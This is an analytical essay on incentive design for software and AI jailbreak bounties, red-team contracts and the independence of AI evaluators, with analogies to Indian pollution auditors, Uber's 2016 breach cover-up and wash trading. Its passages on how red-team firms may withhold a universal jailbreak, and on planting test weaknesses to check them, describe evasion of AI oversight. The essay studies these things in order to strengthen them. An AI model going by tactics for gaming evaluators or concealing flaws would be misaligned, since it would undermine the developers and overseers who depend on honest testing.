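These checks exclude some honest finders. HackerOne normally requires finders to be at least 18, though younger ones can ask about alternatives. It makes no exceptions for people whose documents its verification partner doesn't support. Some people also won't want to give a platform their passport, even though HackerOne lets them use an email alias with the programmes they report to. These finders can still report flaws through both platforms' unpaid disclosure programmes, which don't require verification.

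A payer could check identity only when it is about to pay. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* page for Firedancer asks successful finders for a passport or other government ID and proof of address. This spares people who find nothing from the check. It does less than an earlier check to stop junk reports, but it is enough to stop one person from collecting under two names. The payer should remove unverified accounts from the count before it divides the pool. Otherwise, a cheat could abandon his second account and still reduce everyone else's share.

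Two friends who share one discovery would both still pass an identity check. Under an equal split with one honest rival, the pair would collect $20,000 instead of the $15,000 they would get from a single report. A contest that relies on identity checks should therefore keep some decay in its formula, even if the decay is too weak to remove the whole gain.

### Charging for each report

In October 2026 the Firedancer team began requiring finders to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, worth about $100, for each report they wanted considered for a bounty. Finders don't get it back even if the report is a valid duplicate. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports another blockchain, also requires a small non-refundable payment. On its submission form, it warns of slower replies because of a large increase in reports, and it discards reports without a clear working example.

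A charge works better against careless reports than against second accounts. A report with a one in a thousand chance of earning $30,000 is worth $30 on average, so filing it loses money on average if the charge is $100. But if a second account earns a cheat an extra $5,000 under an equal split, he still gains $4,900 after the charge. To stop him, the charge would have to be at least $5,000, which few honest finders would risk.

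Even a $100 charge is a lot for a report of a minor flaw. A finder with a valid report worth $250, and a 50% chance that somebody else filed first, would expect to make only $25 after the charge. In return, Firedancer raised its rewards until 20 November. It doubled its usual payments, to between $2,000 and $200,000, and tripled them for flaws in Solana's new consensus system.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in Management Science, models a firm that rewards the first outsider who reports a flaw. Each hacker chooses how hard to search, and some may prefer to exploit the flaw. In this model, policies that reduce duplicate reports, including a tax on them, can leave the firm worse off, which is another reason for caution. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but a charge on duplicates could plausibly do harm because hackers don't know whether they will be first when they start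 searching, so the charge makes every search less attractive.

A refundable deposit would be fairer. The payer could return it for any valid report, including an honest duplicate, and destroy it if the report is worthless. A cheat would also get his deposit back for a valid second report, but a $100 charge would not have deterred him anyway. Destroying the deposit is better than keeping it, because a payer that kept the money would profit from rejecting reports.

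### Reserving higher rewards for trusted finders

GitHub has moved its best rewards to an invitation-only tier. It has also replaced its public reward ranges with fixed payments for reports made on or after 27 July (GitHub, 2026). The old ranges in the table come from *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (The Hacker News, 2026).

| Severity | Old public reward | New public reward | Invitation tier |
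|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $20,000–$30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ |

To qualify, a finder needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Finders without a good enough record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions to the public programme. A second account is less useful under this system because it starts with no record and earns the lower rates. A ban also costs an established finder more because he would lose the higher rates.

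According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at higher tiers. This similarly rewards people for keeping all their findings in one account, but friends could still pool their findings under one name to climb faster.

The gap between GitHub's tiers can also give a newcomer a reason to report his most dangerous flaw last. Suppose he has seven low-severity flaws and one critical flaw, and expects an invitation to the higher tier as soon as he qualifies. If he reports the critical flaw first, he gets $10,000 for it and then $7,000 for the others at the higher rate, or $17,000 in all. If he reports the seven minor flaws first, he gets $1,750 for them and then at least $30,000 for the critical one, which is at least $14,750 more in total.

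GitHub could remove most of this incentive by retroactively paying the higher rates for the findings that earned a finder the invitation. He would then get the same total whichever order he reported his findings in. GitHub would also have to specify how recent the qualifying findings must be and whether meeting the threshold guarantees an invitation, both of which The Hacker News found unclear in GitHub's announcement.

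Some projects restrict newcomers more severely. After a surge in poor reports, Node.js set a minimum score for a finder's past reports (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). Since 19 February, new researchers without a score can't submit through HackerOne and have to contact the project's security team on Slack. Letting newcomers make four initial submissions, as GitHub does, seems a better compromise, because a talented newcomer may have only one serious flaw to report.

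### Paying for research in advance

A grant paid before the search starts removes the reason to report the same flaw twice, as long as the grantee can't also claim a bounty for what she finds. It also pays her for work that finds nothing or finds a flaw that someone else has just reported. In late 2024 the Ethereum Foundation and three partners launched a programme of this kind for individuals with a record of useful security work. The foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes six months of stipends for work that benefits the whole Ethereum network.

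A grantee gets paid even if she does very little, so the payer can ask for working notes and test logs, and refuse a second grant to someone who has nothing to show. It shouldn't judge her only by the number of flaws she reports, because that would bring back the incentive to split one discovery into several. Grants also favour people who already have a reputation, so they can't replace a scheme that is open to strangers.

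In the invented scheme, ten grants of $20,000 would use a fifth of the yearly pool, about as much as seven top-grade awards. The grants would best suit jailbreak research, where many people attack the same public model and may find the same weakness. The developer could keep the remaining $800,000 for open bounties and pay only the first person to file a working example. Some honest finders would get nothing, but they could use their duplicate reports as evidence of their skill when applying for the next round of grants.

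## Who should choose, pay and judge the testers

A red-team contract, like a grant, pays for the search whether or not it finds anything, so a contractor gains nothing by reporting the same flaw under two names. But the developer usually picks the contractor, sets the fee and decides whether to hire it again, and the developer may not want bad news shortly before a launch. Bounties have a related problem when the developer both pays them and decides which claims qualify.

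### Fixed fee or pay per finding

A contractor on a fixed fee may expect a client who gets a clean report to hire them again, which gives them a reason to leave out flaws. Paying per finding encourages exaggeration instead, since a contractor can earn more by reporting one flaw as several or calling a small flaw serious.

Suppose the developer in the invented scheme hires a security firm to attack a new model for 20 working days. Halfway through, the firm finds a universal jailbreak that would delay the launch. A renewed contract next year would bring the firm $60,000 in profit. The firm puts the chance of renewal at 80% if its report is clean and 60% if it reports the jailbreak, so reporting would cost it $12,000 in expected profit.

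The firm also has ten days left. It can spend them looking for a second serious flaw, with a 20% chance of success, or writing up twelve variations on minor flaws it has already found. Assume that a second serious flaw would not further reduce its chance of renewal. The table compares a fixed fee of $100,000, a contract that pays only for findings ($30,000 for a top-grade flaw and $1,000 for a minor one), and a mixed contract that pays an $85,000 fee plus $15,000 for each top-grade flaw.

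| What the firm gains or loses on average | Fixed fee | Pay per finding | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the jailbreak | −$12,000 | +$18,000 | +$3,000 |
| Ten more days of searching | $0 | +$6,000 | +$3,000 |
| Ten days of writing up minor flaws | $0 | +$12,000 | $0 |
| Income if it finds nothing | $100,000 | $0 | $85,000 |

Under the fixed fee, the firm does best by making little effort and not reporting the jailbreak. Pay per finding gets the jailbreak reported, but the firm then earns twice as much from padding as from searching. The firm could also work for a month and earn nothing, so few firms would accept this contract unless it paid much more per finding, which would make padding even more tempting.

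The mixture gives the right incentive in both cases, but only by a small margin. If the firm thought that bad news would cut its chance of renewal to 40%, reporting would cost it $24,000 and the $15,000 bonus would not be enough. The bonus has to exceed the profit from renewal times the drop in the chance of renewal, and the developer can't see either number. The mixture also makes the label "top-grade" worth $15,000, so the firm will argue for that label. A contractor could still make more by passing the jailbreak to her brother to claim a $30,000 bounty, so the exclusion rules are still necessary.

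The payer could let someone other than the developer choose the testing firm. The firm would then have no hope of renewal from the developer, so the payer would not need to offer more than that renewal is worth. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India tested a version of this arrangement.

### The auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

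Factories could still shop around for auditors, despite safeguards that were good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could keep the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

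Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that they identified as subject to the audit rule in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random assignment, 233 plants entered a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while 240 stayed under the old one. The reform had four parts:

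1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.
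4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors they might be checked. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the rechecks found 59% of the plants above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

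The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, leaving roughly 5%. This might have happened because better auditors joined the reformed system, but 15 of the 34 audit firms working in 2010 operated under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the reformed system, though this comparison doesn't account for differences in actual pollution. When Duflo and colleagues instead compared each firm's readings with the rechecks, the estimated effect was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

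Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey of 408 plants about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and could have been chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. As a result, the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

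### What the experiment can't separate

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. A developer that copied only the cheapest part, such as paying auditors through an intermediary, couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks. Reported pollution in the reformed group drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus mattered, but it wasn't randomly assigned, and something else could have changed at the same time. Rechecks may also have worked on their own, because auditors who had recently had one reported more accurately even for plants under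 the old system.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need each other, and I find no strong reason in the data to doubt it.

Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win business, however often someone rechecked its work. If nobody rechecked the work, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment from the plant. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an auditor with no tie to the plant has a reason to make up the numbers.

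About 30% of plants in both groups filed no audit report in a typical year, so better pay for auditors did nothing about plants that avoided audits. The experiment lasted only two years, and study funds paid the auditors. A permanent scheme would need a levy or a budget, and whoever controlled that money might come under pressure too.

### Choosing red teams the same way

Suppose five AI developers pay into a common fund. An administrator keeps a list of qualified firms, draws one at random for each test and pays it a flat fee that covers the work. A developer may object to a firm only for a stated conflict of interest, since a free veto would let developers shop around again. The administrator should draw only from firms with the right skills for the test, because a team that is good at breaking into web servers may be useless at testing a biology filter.

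A red team's work is harder to recheck than a pollution auditor's. Two people who measure the same chimney should get about the same number, but two competent red teams often find different flaws. If each team independently has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, the first will miss, and the second will find, about a quarter of all flaws, so these misses are not evidence that the first team was lazy or dishonest.

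The payer can get around this problem by planting weaknesses in a test copy of the system and checking whether the team reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version from Rahman (2012), in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the agent reports it. Suppose a careful team finds each of five planted weaknesses 60% of the time, and a team that hardly looks finds each 20% of the time. With a pass mark of two, the careful team passes 91% of the time and the other team 26%. One contract is therefore too little evidence to judge a firm on, but several would be informative.

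Some of the test weaknesses should be serious enough to delay a launch, because a firm that wants to please the developer might report every minor weakness and leave out the serious ones. Nobody on the launch team should know what the weaknesses are, and the administrator must keep them out of the released model.

A single developer with no common fund can still do part of this. It can take the choice of firm away from the team whose product is under test, and fix the number of contracts in advance, so that an unfavourable report can't lose the firm its next contract. It should also be suspicious of a red-team bid too low to cover the promised days of skilled labour. In Gujarat, the low price of audits was a sign that auditors weren't doing the work.

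### Who decides that a finding counts

Even when testers are well chosen, someone has to judge their findings. A developer that judges claims itself saves money, and perhaps embarrassment, each time it rejects one. But it also has a reason to be fair, at least where finders can tell when it isn't, because they will stop reporting to a developer with a reputation for cheating them.

Anthropic has sole discretion in its programme for universal jailbreaks and keeps its rubric internal, which makes its judgements hard to check. The non-disclosure agreement lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or identify other participants. Anthropic may also keep using whatever they submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation".

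These terms keep dangerous methods out of circulation and stop finders from tailoring their answers to the rubric. But a finder who thinks Anthropic wrongly rejected her report has no published standard to appeal to and can't show her jailbreak to an outside expert. If Anthropic rejected good reports, it could still use them to improve its filters. Nothing suggests that it does this, but outsiders can't check under these terms.

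Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, the project that pays for the contest can comment on the reports, but the judge makes the decisions, including which reports are duplicates. The project and certified finders then have 48 hours to object, and must do so through a formal process because nobody may contact the judge directly. After that, the decision is final. Code4rena's *Awarding process* adds that outsiders should be able to reconstruct the awards from two public data files.

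Code4rena describes the judge's pay as a share of the prize pool, while Zellic calls it a separate fee. Either way, the judge gains nothing by accepting more or fewer reports if the amount doesn't depend on those decisions. If the pool is fixed, the project also saves no money by refusing a report, because the money goes to other finders, and this removes the worst conflict of interest in an ordinary bounty.

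A fixed fee leaves two other problems. A judge who gets $5,000 for a contest earns $50 per report if there are 100 reports but only $5 if there are 1,000, which gives the judge a reason to skim when a contest is busy. The judge can also still favour a friend when grading severity or deciding on partial credit. The 48-hour window helps with obvious favouritism, but it is short if someone has to read hundreds of other people's reports to notice a pattern.

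Immunefi lets the project make the first decision, but the project must follow its published terms. *The Bug Bounty Program Is Law* explains that if a programme promises at least $50,000 for a critical flaw, the project can't bargain the finder down or change the terms after receiving her report. A finder who disagrees can ask for Immunefi's mediators, who compare the report with the programme's text. Immunefi normally removes projects that refuse to honour their terms.

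This protects finders well if a project changes its mind, but only where the written terms commit the project to something. In Immunefi's own example, a programme lets the project decide whether to count damage to its reputation, so a finder can't demand a payment based on her own estimate of that damage. A mediator could do little under terms like Anthropic's, because a developer that reserves all discretion has made no promise that a mediator could hold it to. The mediators also work for a company that needs projects as customers, though it needs finders too.

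### The payment that hid a breach at Uber

Uber used its bounty programme to conceal a crime. In 2014 a hacker had found a login key in public code and used it to download data about Uber's drivers. The breach exposed the names and licence numbers of 50,000 people, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began to investigate Uber's security. In 2015 Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its security chief, and he testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

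In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's systems again in much the same way. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) describes how they downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and a group of staff tracked the hackers down and got them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that recast the theft as research under Uber's bounty programme. Uber paid them $100,000 for their signatures and a promise to delete the data.

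The agreement didn't mention that the hackers had downloaded anything. They first signed it under pseudonyms, then again under their real names once Uber had identified them. Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the "contract". He didn't tell the general counsel, but he told other employees that he had. Meanwhile, he approved new statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted.

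Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely claimed that nobody had downloaded data. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

A jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony one knows about (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*). The judge sentenced him in May 2023 to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Business Law Today, 2025).

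On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in March 2025, holding that access is authorised only if the person has permission at the time. It wrote that the hackers' conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". In November it amended the opinion and refused a rehearing. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joseph Sullivan v. United States* (2026). The Court declined to hear the case on 29 June, according to its *Order List* (2026), so the conviction stands.

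The ruling also protects honest researchers. The court reasoned that if a company could grant permission retroactively, it could presumably withdraw it retroactively too, which might make criminals of researchers who had followed the rules. Retroactive permission could also let hackers steal data first and then demand a bounty agreement as part of the ransom. But the court did not decide whether a bounty programme can authorise qualified researchers in advance to access protected computers, so they still face some legal uncertainty.

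At Uber, the person whose record the breach would damage helped draft the secrecy agreement. Telling the chief executive was a weak safeguard because he also had reasons to avoid another scandal. Under a better rule, the legal department and an independent board member would receive any claim in which the finder took users' data or broke the programme's rules, and they would decide whom to notify before the developer paid anything from the bounty budget. The developer should also never write new terms to fit something a finder has already done.

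### Independence of AI evaluators

Organisations that evaluate AI models for safety face the same questions about choice and pay. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, has a policy of not taking payment from AI developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither risks losing a fee from developers, but both rely on them for early access to unreleased models. An evaluator that publishes unwelcome results could have more trouble getting access next time, and that risk can create the same pressure as the risk of losing a contract.

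The security firms that OpenAI recently engaged, Cathedral and Hacktron, are more exposed to that pressure because the client chose them. That doesn't make them dishonest, and firms that find flaws for a living have a reputation to protect. But a customer should give more weight to a serious flaw they report than to a clean result.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see failed tests and internal arguments that never reach a written report, but would also be closer to the people being evaluated. Some psychologists think auditors can't stay impartial once deeply involved with a client. It is mildly encouraging that the auditors in Gujarat reported differently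 when their incentives changed.

The value of these pledges depends on their terms. If the developer picks the evaluators, can end their placement at will and must approve what they publish, it has as much influence over them as a Gujarat factory had over its auditor. An outside body could instead choose them for a fixed period, and the developer could be allowed to remove hazardous details, but not conclusions, from their reports.

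State laws may settle some of these questions. Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers, and California lawmakers have pursued a public registry of AI auditors. The 2025 text of California's Assembly Bill 1405 would have auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. A registry makes it easier to find auditors and to ban bad ones. But Gujarat certified its auditors and could ban them, and many still filed false readings. The provisions to look for in any audit law are therefore those on who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone rechecks the work.

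Choosing better contractors still leaves out people whom nobody hired. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that AI lags far behind software security in handling reports from outsiders. They propose standard forms for reporting flaws, broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw may affect. They don't test whether these measures work. The shared system matters for secrecy terms because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, and a finder who is allowed to tell only the first company can't warn the second.

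### Why developers want to keep control

Developers have good reasons to resist some of this. Biological jailbreaks can't be judged in public like entries in a blockchain contest. Disclosing details of a filter helps the next attacker. A developer may also have to act within hours, while an outside judge could take weeks.

These are reasons for the developer to control who sees a report and when the fix goes in, but they are weaker reasons for it to decide alone whether the finder gets paid. An outside judge can sign the same non-disclosure agreement as the finders and read reports on the developer's own secure machines. The developer can also fix a flaw the day it is reported and let the judge decide on payment two weeks later.

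The cost is also manageable. Suppose the developer in the invented scheme refuses 200 reports a year. An outside judge could review a random 40 of them, plus any refusal that a finder appeals. At $500 per report, the random sample would cost $20,000, or 2% of the pool. The judge should receive the same fee whether or not they uphold the refusal, and should serve a single fixed term so that neither the developer nor a popular finder can offer a renewal. Money saved by refusing reports should stay in the reward pool instead of returning to the developer's general budget.

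Few people can grade answers about dangerous biology, and many of them have worked for an AI developer or hope to. A small developer may have to accept a judge with declared ties. It could then choose a second judge with different ties.

The secrecy terms can be narrower too. A developer could use wording like this:

"You agree to keep the method, the questions and the model's answers confidential. You may tell anyone that you filed a report, when you filed it, and whether we paid you. You may show the full report to our outside judge. Ninety days after we fix the flaw, you may ask the judge for permission to publish a description or warn another developer, and the judge may refuse only if this would help someone cause serious harm. Nothing in this agreement stops you from speaking to a regulator, the police or a court."

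## How other markets exclude self-dealing from rewards for volume

An outside judge can examine each disputed claim, but people further from the testing usually see only totals. A public fund that subsidises bounties knows how much a developer paid out, and an insurer or regulator may know how many flaws the developer paid for. If any of them rewards a higher total, the developer has a reason to inflate it. Exchanges that pay customers to trade have the same problem on a much larger scale.

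### When trading with oneself pays

Traders prefer a busy market, where they can easily find someone to trade with, so many exchanges pay a small reward for each dollar traded. The cheapest way to earn it may be a wash trade, in which the same party is in effect both buyer and seller. This raises the exchange's volume without a real change of ownership. Someone with two accounts can do this repeatedly, much as a finder with several accounts can report one flaw several times.

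Suppose an exchange pays a reward of $r$ per dollar traded and charges a fee of $f$, and the trader has other costs of $c$ per dollar. Trading with oneself is profitable when:

$$r > f + c$$

With a reward of 1%, a fee of 0.6% and other costs of 0.1%, $1,000,000 of self-trades earns $10,000 and costs $7,000. An honest trader also risks losing money if the price moves, but a self-trader doesn't, because one of his accounts gains whatever the other loses.

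In 2018, the cryptocurrency exchange FCoin set its reward for trading above its trading fee. According to an analysis quoted in CryptoSlate's *How some cryptocurrency exchanges incentivize wash trading*, it added a 10% bonus on 8 August because rival exchanges had begun refunding more than 100% of trading fees. Its volume then rose by nearly 7,000%, to more than $2 billion. The figures don't show how much of this volume was self-trading, but any refund above 100% pays people to trade with themselves if their other costs are small enough.

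dYdX, an exchange that runs on a blockchain, uses the inequality as a design rule. dYdX's *Trading Rewards* lists "Self-trading should not be profitable" among the programme's goals. dYdX makes rewards proportional to the fees traders pay, and caps the total at the net fees it collects in the same block, or batch of transactions. A self-trader can then get back no more than he paid.

An exchange that applies this rule has to count every reward that one trade can earn. Gemini, a cryptocurrency company, runs a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Its *Taker Rewards Program* pays people who accept posted offers, and Gemini has other rewards for people who post them. A customer may qualify for both, so someone who secretly controlled both sides of a trade would compare the combined rewards with the combined fees.

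The average reward can also understate the incentive to self-trade. Under terms that took effect on 1 November 2026, Gemini pays $200,000 to someone who accepts $10 million of offers in a steady month, or 2% of the volume. A trader with $9.5 million would get $95,000 in daily rewards, at 1% of volume, and a $30,000 bonus. Adding $500,000 of self-trades would move him into the top tier and earn him $75,000 more, or 15% of the added volume, so a fee well above 2% might not deter him.

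To prevent self-dealing, Gemini counts only "bona fide" trades, bars affiliates of its market makers (firms that undertake to keep offers open) and caps each participant's total at $250,000. It would have less need to catch people who break these rules if its tiers were smoother.

### How regulated exchanges write their programmes

US exchanges file their incentive programmes with the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In August 2026, its staff warned exchanges that steeply tiered rewards can encourage people to trade only to reach a volume target, which raises the risk of wash trading (O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*).

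*CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rest of the letter. An exchange should work out what behaviour each incentive might encourage, then design its monitoring to catch that behaviour. It should avoid programmes that guarantee a profit, and it invites more scrutiny if it pays more than the programme's aim requires. Secret discounts and one-off perks are also a problem. To change the terms materially, the exchange must file a new version with every change marked.

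Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* notes that exchanges must also publish the non-confidential parts of their filings. Bounty schemes could copy this requirement. Uber's staff were able to write a special agreement for the hackers who had stolen its data partly because nobody outside a small group had to see the new terms.

Kalshi, another prediction market, refunds large traders between 3% and 30% of their exchange fees, depending on volume, under its *December 2025 Large Volume OTC Swap Trading Rebate Program* (2025). Someone who traded with himself would lose at least 70% of the fees he paid. Kalshi also subtracts any other incentive he earned that month, so he couldn't combine rewards. The programme, as filed, runs until late 2027 unless Kalshi changes or ends it sooner.

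The programme excludes Kalshi's own affiliates. Participants must attest that their trades offset risks from private swap contracts, and Kalshi can audit these statements. It can also remove anyone whose participation its chief regulatory officer considers "abusive or in any way inconsistent with the purpose of the Program". This wording is broad enough to cover tricks nobody predicted, but the officer who decides works for the company that earns the fees.

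Traders who self-deal risk enforcement action as well as the loss of their rebates. *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026), a note by the law firm Willkie, lists wash sales and pre-arranged trades among the illegal practices that the CFTC says it can pursue on prediction markets.

In a 2024 filing about market makers, Kalshi set a more specific rule for trades under common ownership. It denied any incentive for direct or indirect trades within one firm, even if its rulebook allowed them. This distinction is useful for bounties because a payer can likewise accept something without rewarding it.

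Kalshi tried a simpler test in June 2026, when it offered $1.2 million to people who posted offers on "combos", contracts that depend on several events. Under the *Combo Incentive Program*, a trade earned no credit if both parties had joined the programme. Kalshi could apply this rule without knowing who owned either account. But a cheat could enrol only one of his accounts and trade with it from another, so the rule can't replace a check on ownership.

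### LooksRare and the one-day-old market

LooksRare was a marketplace for NFTs, blockchain tokens that typically represent ownership of a digital picture. It opened on 10 January 2022 and paid both buyers and sellers in its own token, LOOKS. According to *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023), the number of suspected wash trades across the NFT markets it examined peaked the next day. Meebits, the collection with the most suspected wash trades at the peak, had nearly 93% of its transactions on LooksRare.

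The timing alone doesn't prove that the rewards caused the peak, but some of the individual trades are hard to explain otherwise. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) describes two colluding accounts that traded the same NFT eight times, for a total of about 5,734 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. They then claimed LOOKS worth about $1.49 million. Assuming a rough price of $3,000 per ether, the reward was nearly 9% of the volume, so a fee of several percent would still have left them a profit.

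The same study describes an older scheme on OpenSea, a rival marketplace. Three accounts traded an NFT in a circle to make it look popular, then sold it for 14.85 ether after buying it for 0.99, making more than $44,000. This scheme works only if somebody outside the group buys the NFT at the inflated price. LooksRare's rewards removed the need for an outside buyer, because the marketplace itself paid the cheats.

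LooksRare later raised its fees and limited how many tokens it gave out each day, but the data in *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) suggest that many people continued to exploit the system. Some simple arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose a marketplace shares a daily pool of $R$ among traders in proportion to their volume. With a total volume of $V$, the reward per dollar is $R/V$. If many self-traders compete and have no costs except the fee, they keep adding volume until the reward falls to the fee:

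$$\frac{R}{V} = f \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{R}{f}$$

With a pool of $1,000,000 a day and a 2% fee, daily volume reaches $50 million. If honest traders account for $5 million of that, the other 90% is fake. Doubling the fee to 4% halves the volume to $25 million, but 80% of it is still fake. The fee would have to reach 20% to drive out the self-traders, and few honest traders would pay that.

A single self-trader would stop much sooner, at about $11 million with the 2% fee, because each new trade reduces the reward on his earlier ones. With many self-traders, the marketplace collects $1,000,000 in fees, as much as it pays out in rewards. It may therefore be slow to stop them, especially if the high volume attracts new customers.

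A cap on the reward per contract avoids this problem. Kalshi's *August 2025 Volume Incentive Program* (2025) divided a fixed sum for each market among participants in proportion to their trading volume, but paid no participant more than half a cent per contract. Someone trading between two of their own accounts could therefore earn at most one cent per contract, even if few others were trading. Any fund that divides a fixed sum among developers in proportion to their bounty spending needs a similar cap.

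### How much fake trading researchers can detect

Estimates of wash trading depend heavily on the method. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 markets on Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a blockchain. The study flagged any trade with the same account on both sides, and any pair of trades in which two accounts swapped roles in the same market within 128 blocks (a few minutes).

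This test flagged 0.97% of trading in the median market, more than 4.5% in one market in ten, and 22.2% in the worst. The median counts every market equally, regardless of size, so it isn't an estimate of the fake share of Polymarket's total volume.

The study presents its figures as a lower bound because its test would miss three accounts that trade in a circle. Researchers can catch some circles by mapping connections among many accounts. The study also cites Cong and colleagues, who had no account records and instead tested whether exchanges' reported trade sizes looked natural, for example in their first digits and rounding. They documented wash shares of 25% to 70% on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. But those exchanges had other reasons to inflate their volume, such as a higher place in public rankings, so the range doesn't necessarily apply to Polymarket. The true share there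 could be well above 1%, but the study can't show by how much. Even the strict test may flag some innocent trades, since two busy professionals could swap roles by chance.

Broader methods require more judgement. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) looks for groups of accounts whose trades form loops, then examines how the accounts' balances change. The search has three adjustable thresholds, and loosening them catches more wash trades but probably also flags more honest trades.

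A second check can considerably reduce the number of suspected instances of wash trading. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) searched for wash trading in meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes and internet fads, then applied three further techniques to detailed transaction records. It found strong evidence for 1,014 of the suspected instances, or 31%. The other 69% may be innocent or better hidden. The 1,014 instances affected 75% of the suspected coins, so the problem looks much more widespread when measured by coins than by instances.

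Most of these researchers had a record of the accounts on both sides of each trade. A bounty payer has no comparable record of who told a finder about a flaw, and a developer that makes 40 awards a year has too little data for most statistical tests. So anyone who subsidises bounties should first try to make self-dealing unprofitable, and use detection as a second defence.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

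A wash trade only falsifies trading volume, but a reward can do more damage if it leads people to produce more of what the payer wants to eliminate.

In 1902, Hanoi's French colonial government feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and paid residents to kill rats, accepting the tails as proof. This account comes from Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, which draws on archival research by the historian Michael Vann.

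The reward was one cent per tail. Officials then began to notice live rats without tails. Rat catchers earned the same cent whether or not they killed the rat, so they were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed and provide more tails later.

If the government had required the whole rat, people couldn't have collected rewards for live ones, but they could still have bred rats to kill them. Breeding is profitable whenever raising a rat costs less than the reward, even if the payer verifies every dead rat.

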